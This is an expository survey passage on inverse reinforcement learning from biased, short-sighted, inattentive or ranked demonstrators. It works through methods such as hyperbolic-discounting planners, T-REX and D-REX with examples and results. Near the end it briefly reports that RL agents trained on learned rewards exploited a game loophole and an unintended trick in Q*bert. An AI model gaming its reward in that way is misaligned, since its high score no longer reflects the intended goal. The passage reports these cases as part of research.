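Take again the driver who chose road B on all ten trips. Suppose the observer initially thinks the driver is equally likely to prefer A or B, and would choose the preferred road 90% of the time. Under the noise model, the probability that the driver prefers A falls to about three in ten billion. If the observer also allows a 10% chance that the driver has never noticed A and so always takes B, the probability that the driver prefers A is 19%.

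After a hundred more trips on B, it rises to 50%. A driver who knew both roads would almost certainly have taken A at least once in 110 trips, so the observer concludes that this one doesn't know about A. The record then contains no information about which road the driver would prefer. This conclusion depends on the assumed 90%. If the observer also allowed for a much stronger preference, the record could equally well have come from a driver who knows both roads and strongly prefers B.

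Evans and colleagues wrote their planners as short programs in WebPPL, a programming language that automates Bayesian inference. They inferred a person's preferences, beliefs, type and strength of discounting, and level of random noise, all from a few walks across a small grid. Their algorithm enumerated combinations of possible values, which is practical only for small problems.

### Giving in to temptation

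Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, where a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. Under hyperbolic discounting, which fits people's choices better, the weight is $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. The weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, so a person's preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer.

In one of the walks, Alice heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes on the way. An identical doughnut shop is closer to her starting point, so her route is inefficient whichever food she prefers. Without a model of temptation, the observer has to treat part of the route as random error.

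Hyperbolic discounting explains the whole route. Suppose the doughnut shop is three steps from the start, the café is two steps further on, $k = 1$, and the doughnuts are worth 10. If the café is worth $v$, it counts for $v/6$ at the start and the doughnuts for $10/4 = 2.5$, so Alice sets out for the café only if $v > 15$. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts count for 10 and the café for $v/3$, so she gives in only if $v < 30$. Her route therefore implies that she values the café between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the doughnuts. This range depends on $k$, so when $k$ is unknown, the method infers $k$ and $v$ together.

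Alice is what economists call a naive agent, because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. A sophisticated agent does, and may take a longer route to avoid the shop. In the planner, the expected utility of action $a$ at delay $d$ is

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1 + kd} + E\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big],$$

where $U$ is the undiscounted reward. The naive agent expects to choose $a'$ with the weights it uses now, at delay $d+1$. The sophisticated agent expects to choose it with the weights it will have when it gets there, at delay 0.

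In another test, a fictional person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges also thought the person preferred it. The margin of error on the judges' figure was 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly split. Because the person had no real preference to check, the comparison measures only whether the model's inferences match people's.

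*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that knowing the exact form of the discounting may not be enough. In its example, joining a gym gives a reward of $-1$, exercising one step later gives $-16$, and the benefits one step after that give $30$. With $k = 1$, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the outset, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, however, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$. A naive agent therefore joins but never exercises, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't join.

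Suppose an observer sees a sophisticated person decline to join. The best plan at the outset is to join and exercise if the benefits are worth 30, but to stay away if they are worth only 10. The person stays away in both cases, so the observer can't tell which plan is best. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents that don't discount exponentially, even unlimited observations generally leave the optimal policy undetermined. An optimal exponential discounter's observed behaviour, by contrast, is itself an optimal policy for that environment.

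### False beliefs

A person may plan perfectly well from a false belief. Evans and colleagues represent beliefs as probabilities over possible states of the world, and the simulated person updates these probabilities after seeing something new.

In their example, Beth reaches the vegetarian café by the long route, which leads towards a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. If she was confident it was open, her route suggests she likes noodles best. If she knew it was closed, the route contains no information about how much she likes noodles.

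When the researchers asked people to explain such routes, they cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked those explanations higher, because temptation explains a route like Alice's only if the values of the two foods fall within a narrow range. But another group, who had already seen the same person go to the café twice, rated temptation as the best explanation. A few observations in other situations can therefore help distinguish a bias from a preference.

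In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) consider a person who gives a robot feedback while holding mistaken beliefs about how its actions work. A robot that assumes these beliefs are correct may misinterpret the feedback and learn the wrong preferences.

### Planning only a few steps ahead

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, study short planning horizons on an icy 5-by-5 grid. An agent can fall into a hole, for a penalty of 10, or reach one of two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. It slips sideways on 20% of its moves. In one example, the far reward is worth 4 and the near one is worth either 0 or 1. A rational agent always detours around the hole to the far reward. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes to the near reward if it is worth 1, and to the far one otherwise.

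An observer who knows about the short horizon can tell from this behaviour whether the near reward is worth anything, which the rational agent's behaviour doesn't reveal. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational is misled, because they take its going to the near reward as evidence that the far one isn't much better. An agent with a short enough horizon doesn't consider the far reward at all.

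### Biases that reveal more than rational behaviour

To compare biases, Chan and colleagues started from the Bellman update, the step that a standard planner repeats to calculate the value of each state:

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big).$$

They then changed one part of it at a time.

| Part changed | Bias | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Worse actions sometimes win |
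| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Outcomes seem more certain than they are |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Good or bad outcomes seem too likely |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Large gains and losses shrink, and losses can count for more than gains |
| Sum of rewards | Extremal | The best moment matters, not the total |
| Discounting | Short horizon, low $\gamma$ or hyperbolic discounting | Later rewards count for too little |

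They tested these planners on 20 random problems with ten states and two actions each. There were 64 possible rewards, and the observer knew the exact bias. They scored the observer by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better.

With records of 30 steps, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did. Optimism helped most, followed by one setting of the illusion-of-control model and by moderate noise. At that illusion-of-control setting, the person treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, which is the opposite of what the name suggests.

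These are the best settings for each bias, and many others made inference harder, especially the most extreme ones. Completely random behaviour contains no information about the reward. A bias helps when it makes behaviour depend more on the reward. With Boltzmann noise, for example, how often a driver takes the better road depends on how much better it is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals the reward completely, while optimal behaviour reveals nothing about it.

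They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. An observer's log loss was 1.386 before seeing any driving. It fell to 0.690 after watching a driver who planned three steps ahead and 0.824 with five steps, but only to 1.383 with seven. The drivers with the shorter horizons left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged under all four rewards. Levine and Koltun's method, which requires only local optimality, showed the same pattern. The similarity between its estimated weights and the true ones, where 1 means they match perfectly in direction, was 0.999, 0.940 and 0.350 for horizons of three, five and seven steps.

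Chan and colleagues suggest that people might learn to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly to give robots more information. They haven't tested this with real people, and in the driving example the informative behaviour includes driving off the road.

### The cost of the wrong model

All of these benefits require the observer to know the bias. When Chan and colleagues instead modelled every biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational, the loss in accuracy was far larger than the differences between the biases. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour altogether.

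This can happen because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. With two equally likely rewards, an observer who has seen nothing has a log loss of 0.69. If a wrong model leads the observer to assign the true reward a probability of only 1%, the loss rises to 4.6.

In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed random noise. Modelling a short horizon as a low discount factor, or the reverse, also helped. An approximate model of short-sightedness may therefore be enough if the researcher knows the person is short-sighted.

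All the demonstrators were simulated because measuring the accuracy of an inferred reward requires knowing the true one, and nobody has direct access to a real person's reward. Asking people what they want doesn't solve this, because their answers may be biased too. But the researcher knows exactly which bias a simulated demonstrator has, while real people have several at once, and researchers may not know all of them.

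### Drivers who ignore the ice

Sometimes a person knows that something is on the road but doesn't take it into account. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who includes only some of the objects on the road in a plan. The probability of choosing a set of objects $C$ is proportional to

$$e^{V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + H_\lambda(s,C)}.$$

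Here $V(s,\pi_C)$ is the actual value of driving as if only the objects in $C$ existed, and $H_\lambda$ contains the driver's attentional biases. The term $|C|$ is the number of objects in $C$, so considering each object takes one unit of mental effort. If the bias for ice is −10, the driver is more likely than not to include an ice patch in the plan only if doing so raises $V$ by more than 11. On one map, a driver with this bias crosses the first ice patch and avoids the second. With a bias of −100, the driver crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

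The researchers then gave 100 trips by a driver with the weaker bias to a standard IRL method, which assumes that the driver notices everything. The driver gained 100 for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a cone and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. The ice itself had no reward, but cars on it slipped sideways 40% of the time. The researchers gave the method these rewards but let it add a bonus for driving on ice, with a separate amount for ice between cones. It could also adjust the discount factor and two kinds of random error.

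The standard method could therefore account for inattention only as a liking for ice. The real driver crossed two patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. The fitted driver also behaved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A reward bonus for ice probably can't reproduce inattention because a driver who likes ice still knows that it is slippery and plans for the risk of sliding.

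Banerjee and colleagues looked for a map where the standard method fails, so the example doesn't show how often it fails. Their own method also had an easier task, because it was given the true reward and inferred only the attentional biases. They leave inferring both together for future work. In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but the bias for parked cars less well. The penalty for crashing into a parked car is so large that most drivers take parked cars into account whatever their bias.

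The method also worked on ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, where about 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate the drivers' biases. These drivers were again simulated, but the vehicles around them followed the paths of real ones.

### Looking further ahead in some situations

In Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, the behaviour comes from real people. The method allows a person's planning depth to change from moment to moment, unlike the fixed horizon in the Google Maps study. It trains several policies that share one neural-network reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. Each policy has its own learned estimate of what happens after that. A second network, the router, looks at the current state $s$ and decides how much weight to give each depth $h$:

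$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\,\pi^h(a \mid s).$$

The method first trains the reward and the policies adversarially, with equal weight on each depth. It then freezes them and trains the router to predict the participant's actions.

In one task, 52 people crossed simulated roads under time pressure, and the policies looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway, and the policies looked 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the participant's in episodes not used for training.

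| Model | Crossing roads | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies by state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The full method improves on standard adversarial IRL by 9.8 and 8.9 percentage points. Judging by a comparison with a mixture that stays fixed within an episode, 3.0 and 4.3 of these points come from letting the depth vary by state. Some of the overall improvement may also come from training the router directly on participants' actions, which standard adversarial IRL doesn't do.

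Kim and colleagues then compared the inferred depths with questionnaire responses. In the road-crossing task, more anxious people varied their depth less from one situation to another, with a correlation of −0.295 ($p = 0.033$). After controlling for task score, the correlation was −0.225 and no longer statistically significant.

They correlated impulsivity with the change in planning depth near a vehicle. The correlation was +0.290 on the highway ($p = 0.048$), or +0.423 after controlling for score ($p = 0.003$). In the road-crossing task it was −0.175, or −0.245 with the control, and neither was significant. The opposite signs may be consistent, because near vehicles participants on average planned less far ahead when crossing roads and further ahead on the highway, and more impulsive people tended to show a larger change in both.

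The result for anxiety is fragile. A router trained with a different procedure that stopped earlier predicted new actions slightly better, but its correlation with anxiety was only −0.08. The researchers also simulated participants whose depth didn't depend on the situation, and the method still produced a correlation of −0.24. The original correlation could therefore reflect people's overall mix of depths rather than how they adapt their depth to the situation. On the highway, the ranking of participants by how much their depth changed varied considerably between training runs.

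These correlations justify studying planning depth further, for instance by putting the same people under more or less time pressure. They can't establish that anxiety or impulsivity changes how far ahead people plan, and Kim and colleagues warn against using the estimates for diagnosis.

### Better predictions and better rewards

Behaviour cloning, which doesn't infer a reward, predicted participants' actions better than any of the IRL methods, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that an inferred reward is right. Kim and colleagues' method matched participants' success rates slightly more closely than cloning did, with average errors of 17.8 against 19.0 percentage points for crossing roads and 11.9 against 14.1 on the highway. But its policies had also trained on some of the tasks' own rewards, including collision penalties, so this closer match doesn't come from the inferred reward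 alone.

The inferred rewards correlated with those of standard adversarial IRL at about 0.75 in the road-crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. The result is therefore fairly stable, but the two methods share most of their assumptions and so could share errors too. Kim and colleagues don't treat the inferred reward as the participants' true reward or use it in environments with different dynamics.

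Whether this matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward used for imitation only has to help produce the right behaviour, while one used to learn what a person wants has to be as close as possible to the person's actual preferences. A self-driving car can predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road using an incorrect model that still predicts well, as long as conditions stay similar.

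Economists often need the preferences themselves. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, whose tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world. The tax had varied too little for past data alone to show what a large cut would do, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

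The claim that people would be better off depends on inferring their preferences correctly. Suppose some buyers consistently underestimate what a car will cost to run. A model that assumes they know the cost would understate how much they care about money or overstate how much they care about having a large car. It could still predict sales accurately under the current tax, but it would overestimate how much these buyers gain from owning the cars they choose.

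## Learning from rankings, failures and bounds on error

Researchers have to know what kind of mistake people make before they can build it into a planner as a systematic error. Judging how well someone did is often easier. A driving instructor can see that one lap was better than another, or that a trip ended in a ditch, without knowing why the driver went wrong. Several methods learn from such judgements, and some produce learners that outperform the best demonstration.

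### Knowing which features are good

Feature matching ties a learner to the demonstrator's level because the learner doesn't know in which direction to depart from it. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), keep the linear reward but assume that the user knows, for each feature, whether more of it is good or bad. The user can flip the bad features, so that "collisions" becomes "no collisions", and no true weight is then negative. With the weights scaled to sum to 1, the learner solves

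$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \big[w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E\big].$$

Here $\psi$ is a mixture of policies, and $\mu_E$ is again the demonstrator's list of feature expectations. The learner picks the mixture, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make the learner perform as badly as possible relative to the demonstrator. The value $v^*$ is the improvement over the demonstrator that the learner can guarantee whatever the true weights are.

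Suppose route A is fast, route B is quiet, and route C is neither. A driver takes A on 40% of trips, B on 40% and C on 20%, which gives feature expectations of (0.4, 0.4). A learner that drops C and takes A and B equally often gets (0.5, 0.5), a gain of 0.1 under any weights. Always taking A would gain 0.6 if only speed mattered but lose 0.4 if only quiet mattered. No mixture can guarantee a gain of more than 0.1, because under equal weights every route is worth at most 0.5 and the driver gets 0.4.

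The guaranteed improvement is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has the same value if the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then respond with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the demonstrator.

The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then lowers the weights on features where this policy compares well with the demonstrator, so the other features count more in finding the next policy. After many rounds, it returns an even mixture of all the policies.

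Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm copied its 1.1 collisions per second, while Syed and Schapire's drove equally fast with 0.5. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection algorithm copied that too, but Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed and never hit a car or left the road. It got the same results with no demonstrator at all, which suggests that all the useful information came from knowing whether each feature was good or bad.

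A user who is unsure whether speed is good can include both speed and its negative as features. Any departure from the demonstrator's average speed is then a loss under some weights, so $v^*$ falls to zero and the learner goes back to copying the demonstrator. Neither sign is right for the driver who likes speed except near police cars. The user would also have to supply the combined feature "fast and no police" and know that it is good while speed by itself is bad.

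### Failures and ranked drivers

Labelling a demonstration a failure provides another simple kind of information. In the three-road town, a driver who always takes the main road reveals nothing about how the side street compares with the road past the school. If someone labels a trip past the school a failure, that label provides some of the missing information.

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson adapted maximum-entropy learning to such labels in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016). Brown, Goo and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), describe the learner as matching the feature totals of the successful demonstrations while avoiding those of the failed ones. The method needs labels and a reward that is linear in known features. Each label also covers a whole trip, so if a driver does well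 for an hour and then slides into a ditch, the label doesn't identify which minute caused the failure. The learner can find that only by comparing the trip with successful ones.

Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, sort demonstrators into several ranks instead of two. They wrote the paper in 2011, and Castro posted it in 2019. They prove that an expert's behaviour can hide large differences in reward between the options the expert avoids, as in the three-road town. They look for linear weights that separate the ranks by the widest possible margins, with slack for demonstrators who seem to be in the wrong rank.

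Castro and colleagues tested their method on a 16-by-16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones, although the optimal policy didn't show this. When they added three worse policies, including one that followed the odd rows, the method recovered the preference for even rows. Its policies did at least 20% better than those of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. They also applied the method to GPS records from 5,000 taxis in Hangzhou, ranking drivers by how little of the day they spent without a passenger. This ranking needed no human judge, but it assumes that drivers with few empty hours are good at finding passengers rather than, say, lucky in their shifts.

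### Ranking whole trajectories

Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX, replaces the linear reward with a neural network. It takes a list of demonstrations ranked from worst to best and needs only the states, not the actions. Let $R_\theta(\tau)$ be the sum of the network's rewards along trajectory $\tau$. If $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the model gives this ranking the probability

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}},$$

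and training minimises the sum of $-\ln P$ over all ranked pairs. Two trajectories whose totals differ by 2.2 are ranked correctly with a probability of 90%.

This is the Boltzmann formula again, but it now describes the person who ranks the trajectories instead of the one who produced them. The demonstrations can contain any kind of mistake, even the same one every time, provided that the ranking reflects their quality. The all-zero reward is no longer a solution, because it gives every ranking a probability of only one half. Learning the reward also becomes an ordinary classification problem with no planning inside the loop, and reinforcement learning is run only once, after the reward has been learned.

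A dozen demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so T-REX trains on thousands of pairs of short clips from the demonstrations. For most of the video games tested, the clip from the better demonstration never started earlier than the clip from the worse one. This encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

Suppose three robot runs cover 1, 2 and 3 metres, and a person ranks the longer ones higher. A reward that grows with distance fits this ranking, and a robot trained on it will run as far as it can, perhaps 10 metres. But a reward that rises up to 3 metres and falls afterwards fits equally well. The ranking contains no information about distances beyond 3 metres, so whether the robot beats the best run depends on how the reward network extrapolates.

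### Making rankings out of noise

Ranking demonstrations takes time, and recordings often come without rankings. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which generates its own rankings. D-REX trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then records trajectories in which that policy acts at random some fraction $\eta$ of the time. It does this for several values of $\eta$ and ranks trajectories with less noise higher. The remaining steps are the same as in T-REX. A feature that becomes more common as the noise increases is probably bad, and one that is equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter.

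This works for the driver who takes the better road, A, on nine trips out of ten. The clone also takes A 90% of the time, and adding noise moves that rate towards 50%, so trips with less noise take A more often. The learned reward therefore favours A, and a planner that uses it always takes A and does better than the driver.

For the driver who has never noticed A, the same procedure gives the wrong answer. The clone always takes B, and noise sends it down A on some trips. D-REX ranks those trips lower, even though they are better, and learns to avoid A. The method needs random actions to make performance worse, and this condition fails wherever the demonstrator is reliably wrong. With T-REX, a person could rank a trip on A above a trip on B, but only if someone had recorded a trip on A.

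### Results on games and simulated robots

Both methods used demonstrations from partly trained reinforcement learning agents, so the researchers could measure the true scores. T-REX had 12 ranked demonstrations of each Atari game and D-REX had 10 unranked ones. The demonstrations differed, so the table doesn't compare the two methods with each other.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
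|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and D-REX did so in six of the seven it was tested on. Generative adversarial imitation didn't beat the best demonstration in any of them. However, each result comes from the best of three training runs, and the researchers picked that run by its true score, which someone who had only the learned reward wouldn't know.

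On simulated robots that had to run forward, T-REX outperformed the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality with a two-legged cheetah and a one-legged hopper. With a four-legged robot, it did worse than the demonstrator at one of the two levels. The reward also included a hand-written penalty for using too much force, which by itself didn't make the robots move forward. D-REX raised the cheetah's return from 188 to 973 and the hopper's from 1,168 to 2,072. Adversarial imitation did better on the hopper, reaching 2,700.

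T-REX also tolerated some errors in the rankings. On the hopper, performance held up with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Paid workers who compared videos of the Atari games ranked 63 to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game. With their rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. Another test ranked each robot demonstration by how late in the agent's training it came, on the assumption that a learner improves with practice. The results were mostly comparable to those with true rankings.

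T-REX, trained on correctly ranked recordings of human novices, beat the best human in three of five games. It failed in Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge.

### When extrapolation is justified

D-REX's inventors give a condition under which a learner is sure to beat its demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is linear in some features, which can be the outputs of a network's last hidden layer, and differs from the true reward by at most $\|e\|_\infty$ in any state. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, it is enough that

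$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) \;>\; \|\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi)\|_\infty + \frac{2\|e\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap, where $J$ is the true expected total reward. On the right, the first term is the largest difference in feature expectations between the best policy $\pi^*$ and the learned policy $\hat\pi$. The second is the same penalty as for rewards that are only nearly linear. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward error of 0.05, the demonstrator's expected total reward must be more than 10 below the best policy's for the theorem to guarantee any improvement.

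The condition is easier to meet with a worse demonstrator, who leaves more room for improvement. But a worse demonstrator may also provide poorer data about good behaviour, which makes the reward error larger. Nobody can check the condition in practice, because both the gap and the error depend on the true reward.

Brown and colleagues also explain why rankings should reduce that error. Each comparison between two trajectories cuts the set of possible linear weights, as in Shi and Knox's method. If the cuts were random, seven would be enough to remove 99% of the set. Rankings made by adding noise to the clone produce much less varied cuts. For a single choice among roads, adding noise moves the average features along a straight line from the clone's to those of random choice, so every pair of noise levels makes the same cut. In longer tasks, noise also changes which states the clone reaches,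 so the cuts can differ.

The failures in the experiments fit this account. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored long, close games. Long games had been a sign of good play among the poor demonstrations, but they aren't the goal. In Hero, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, and the agent scored zero.

A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward was right either. T-REX's reward for Q\*bert also tracked the true score poorly, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It had learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In the same game, D-REX's agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

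### How much worse is a noisier trajectory?

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, prove that with three trajectories, D-REX's loss puts the middle one's total reward exactly halfway between those of the other two. This holds whether the noise levels are 0, 50 and 100% or 0, 1 and 100%, although a policy with 1% noise usually performs almost as well as one with none. The flaw is probably less severe in practice, because the proof lets each total vary independently, whereas a network that calculates rewards from states would give similar totals to nearly identical trajectories.

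Chen and colleagues measured how noise affected trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Performance followed an S-shaped curve,

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0,$$

whose height, steepness and position depended on the task. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% for the relationship that D-REX assumes.

Their method first runs adversarial IRL on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It adds noise to this policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the rough reward and fits the curve to the scores. It then trains a new reward so that each trajectory's total reward matches the curve at that trajectory's noise level. The rough reward tends to be unreliable for behaviour unlike that of the policy it was trained with, so they also add noise during the adversarial training.

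The table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards on three simulated robots. It shows the effects of the new loss and the new source of trajectories separately.

| Robot | Cloned policy, D-REX loss | Cloned policy, curve | Noisy adversarial policy, D-REX loss | Noisy adversarial policy, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
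| Four-legged | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

On the hopper, almost all the improvement comes from the better trajectories, and the curve is useless without them. On the four-legged robot, the correlation rises substantially only when the better trajectories and the curve are used together. The ranking loss is therefore only part of the reason D-REX did poorly on these tasks.

Policies trained on the new rewards averaged about three times the return of the demonstrations and nearly twice that of D-REX's policies. For both methods, the researchers picked whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, which again requires knowing the true reward.

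They also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five weak demonstrations. On average, the ball came back 32% faster than in the demonstrations and dropped more sharply. These averages include only successful strokes, and the robot succeeded 75% of the time.

In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) add that random noise may do little harm unless it occurs at a critical moment, and that it produces only some of the ways a person can do badly. They instead degrade the behaviour systematically, and learn rewards that match the true ones about as well as those learned with random noise, or better. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) repeats the more basic objection that more noise may not mean worse performance in complex tasks.

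### Adding weaker demonstrators to an optimal one

Rankings can't express everything a user may know about quality. If two drivers each know a different shortcut, neither is better overall, but the user may still have a rough bound on how far each falls short of the best possible driving. The definition of the feasible reward set can include this bound directly.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) starts with one optimal demonstrator and adds others whose values are at most a known amount $\xi$ below the optimal value. In the three-road town, rewards of 0.9 and −100 for the school road both fitted a driver who always took the main road. Suppose a second driver always takes the school road, and the observer knows that this earns at most 0.2 less per trip than the main road. The school road's reward must then lie within 0.2 of the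 main road's, which rules out −100. The side street's reward is still undetermined, because neither driver uses it.

The second driver is informative because they behave differently but do nearly as well. They would add nothing if they also took the main road, or if their bound were so loose that any behaviour satisfied it. Rare actions are also less informative. If the second driver takes the school road on only one trip in ten and the main road otherwise, the same average loss of 0.2 allows the school road to be worse by as much as 2.

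The extra demonstrators can also increase the amount of data needed. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller feasible set is at least as hard as estimating the original one. It can be much harder when the weaker demonstrators behave randomly, because the learner must estimate the probabilities of their actions. Their results are theoretical, and they leave practical algorithms for later work.

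### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal demonstrator. They require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, so that a bound has a fixed meaning. For demonstrator $k$, with occupancy measure $d_k$ and bound $\epsilon_k$, a reward $r$ is feasible if

$$\max_{d}\ r \cdot d - r \cdot d_k \leq \epsilon_k,$$

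where $d$ ranges over the occupancy measures of all policies. The joint feasible set contains the rewards that pass this test for every demonstrator.

Suppose two demonstrators each choose among options A, B and C, and each can earn at most 0.5 less than the best available reward. The first picks A half the time and B half the time. If only C were good, with rewards (0, 0, 1), this demonstrator would earn 0 when 1 was available. That gap is larger than 0.5, so "only C is good" is ruled out. The second demonstrator splits evenly between A and C, which rules out "only B is good" in the same way. Of the three simplest explanations, this leaves "only A is good", under which each demonstrator is wrong half the time and has a gap of exactly 0.5, the most allowed.

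Many other rewards also satisfy the bounds. One is the uniform reward, under which every choice is optimal. Another is $(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, which gives A zero reward, makes C best, and leaves the demonstrators with gaps of $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac13$. The bounds alone therefore don't establish that A is good.

To select one reward, Kim and colleagues compare the demonstrators with a baseline policy that the user believes to be much worse. They choose the feasible reward that most favours the average demonstrator over this baseline. In the example, the average demonstrator picks A, B and C with probabilities $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$. Against a baseline that picks at random, the advantage is

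$$\tfrac16 r_A - \tfrac1{12} r_B - \tfrac1{12} r_C,$$

which is highest when only A is good.

When the driver who has never noticed road A keeps taking road B, a noise model counts each trip as more evidence for B. With a bound on the driver's error, the extra trips only confirm what the driver does, and the set of feasible rewards stays the same. Kim and colleagues use a similar case to show how maximum entropy can fail. Given one nearly perfect demonstrator and enough bad ones, it learns the wrong reward because the bad demonstrations outweigh the good ones. Bounds on error prevent this, provided the user knows which demonstrator is nearly perfect.

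They also prove that the demonstrators can reveal which rewards make the best policy optimal even if none of them is close to that policy. This requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's bound rules it out. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

### Portals and tool calls

The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that act as shortcuts. In the harder of two tests, each demonstrator knew one portal and otherwise walked as if portals didn't exist. Kim and colleagues recorded 100 trajectories from each demonstrator. To judge a learned reward, they measured how much less of that reward the truly optimal policy, which uses every portal, earned than the policy that maximizes it.

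As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy. At each portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past, so the one who used it looks like an exception in a model based on how often people do things. In the easier test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth was optimal. The gap then fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with the new method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy.

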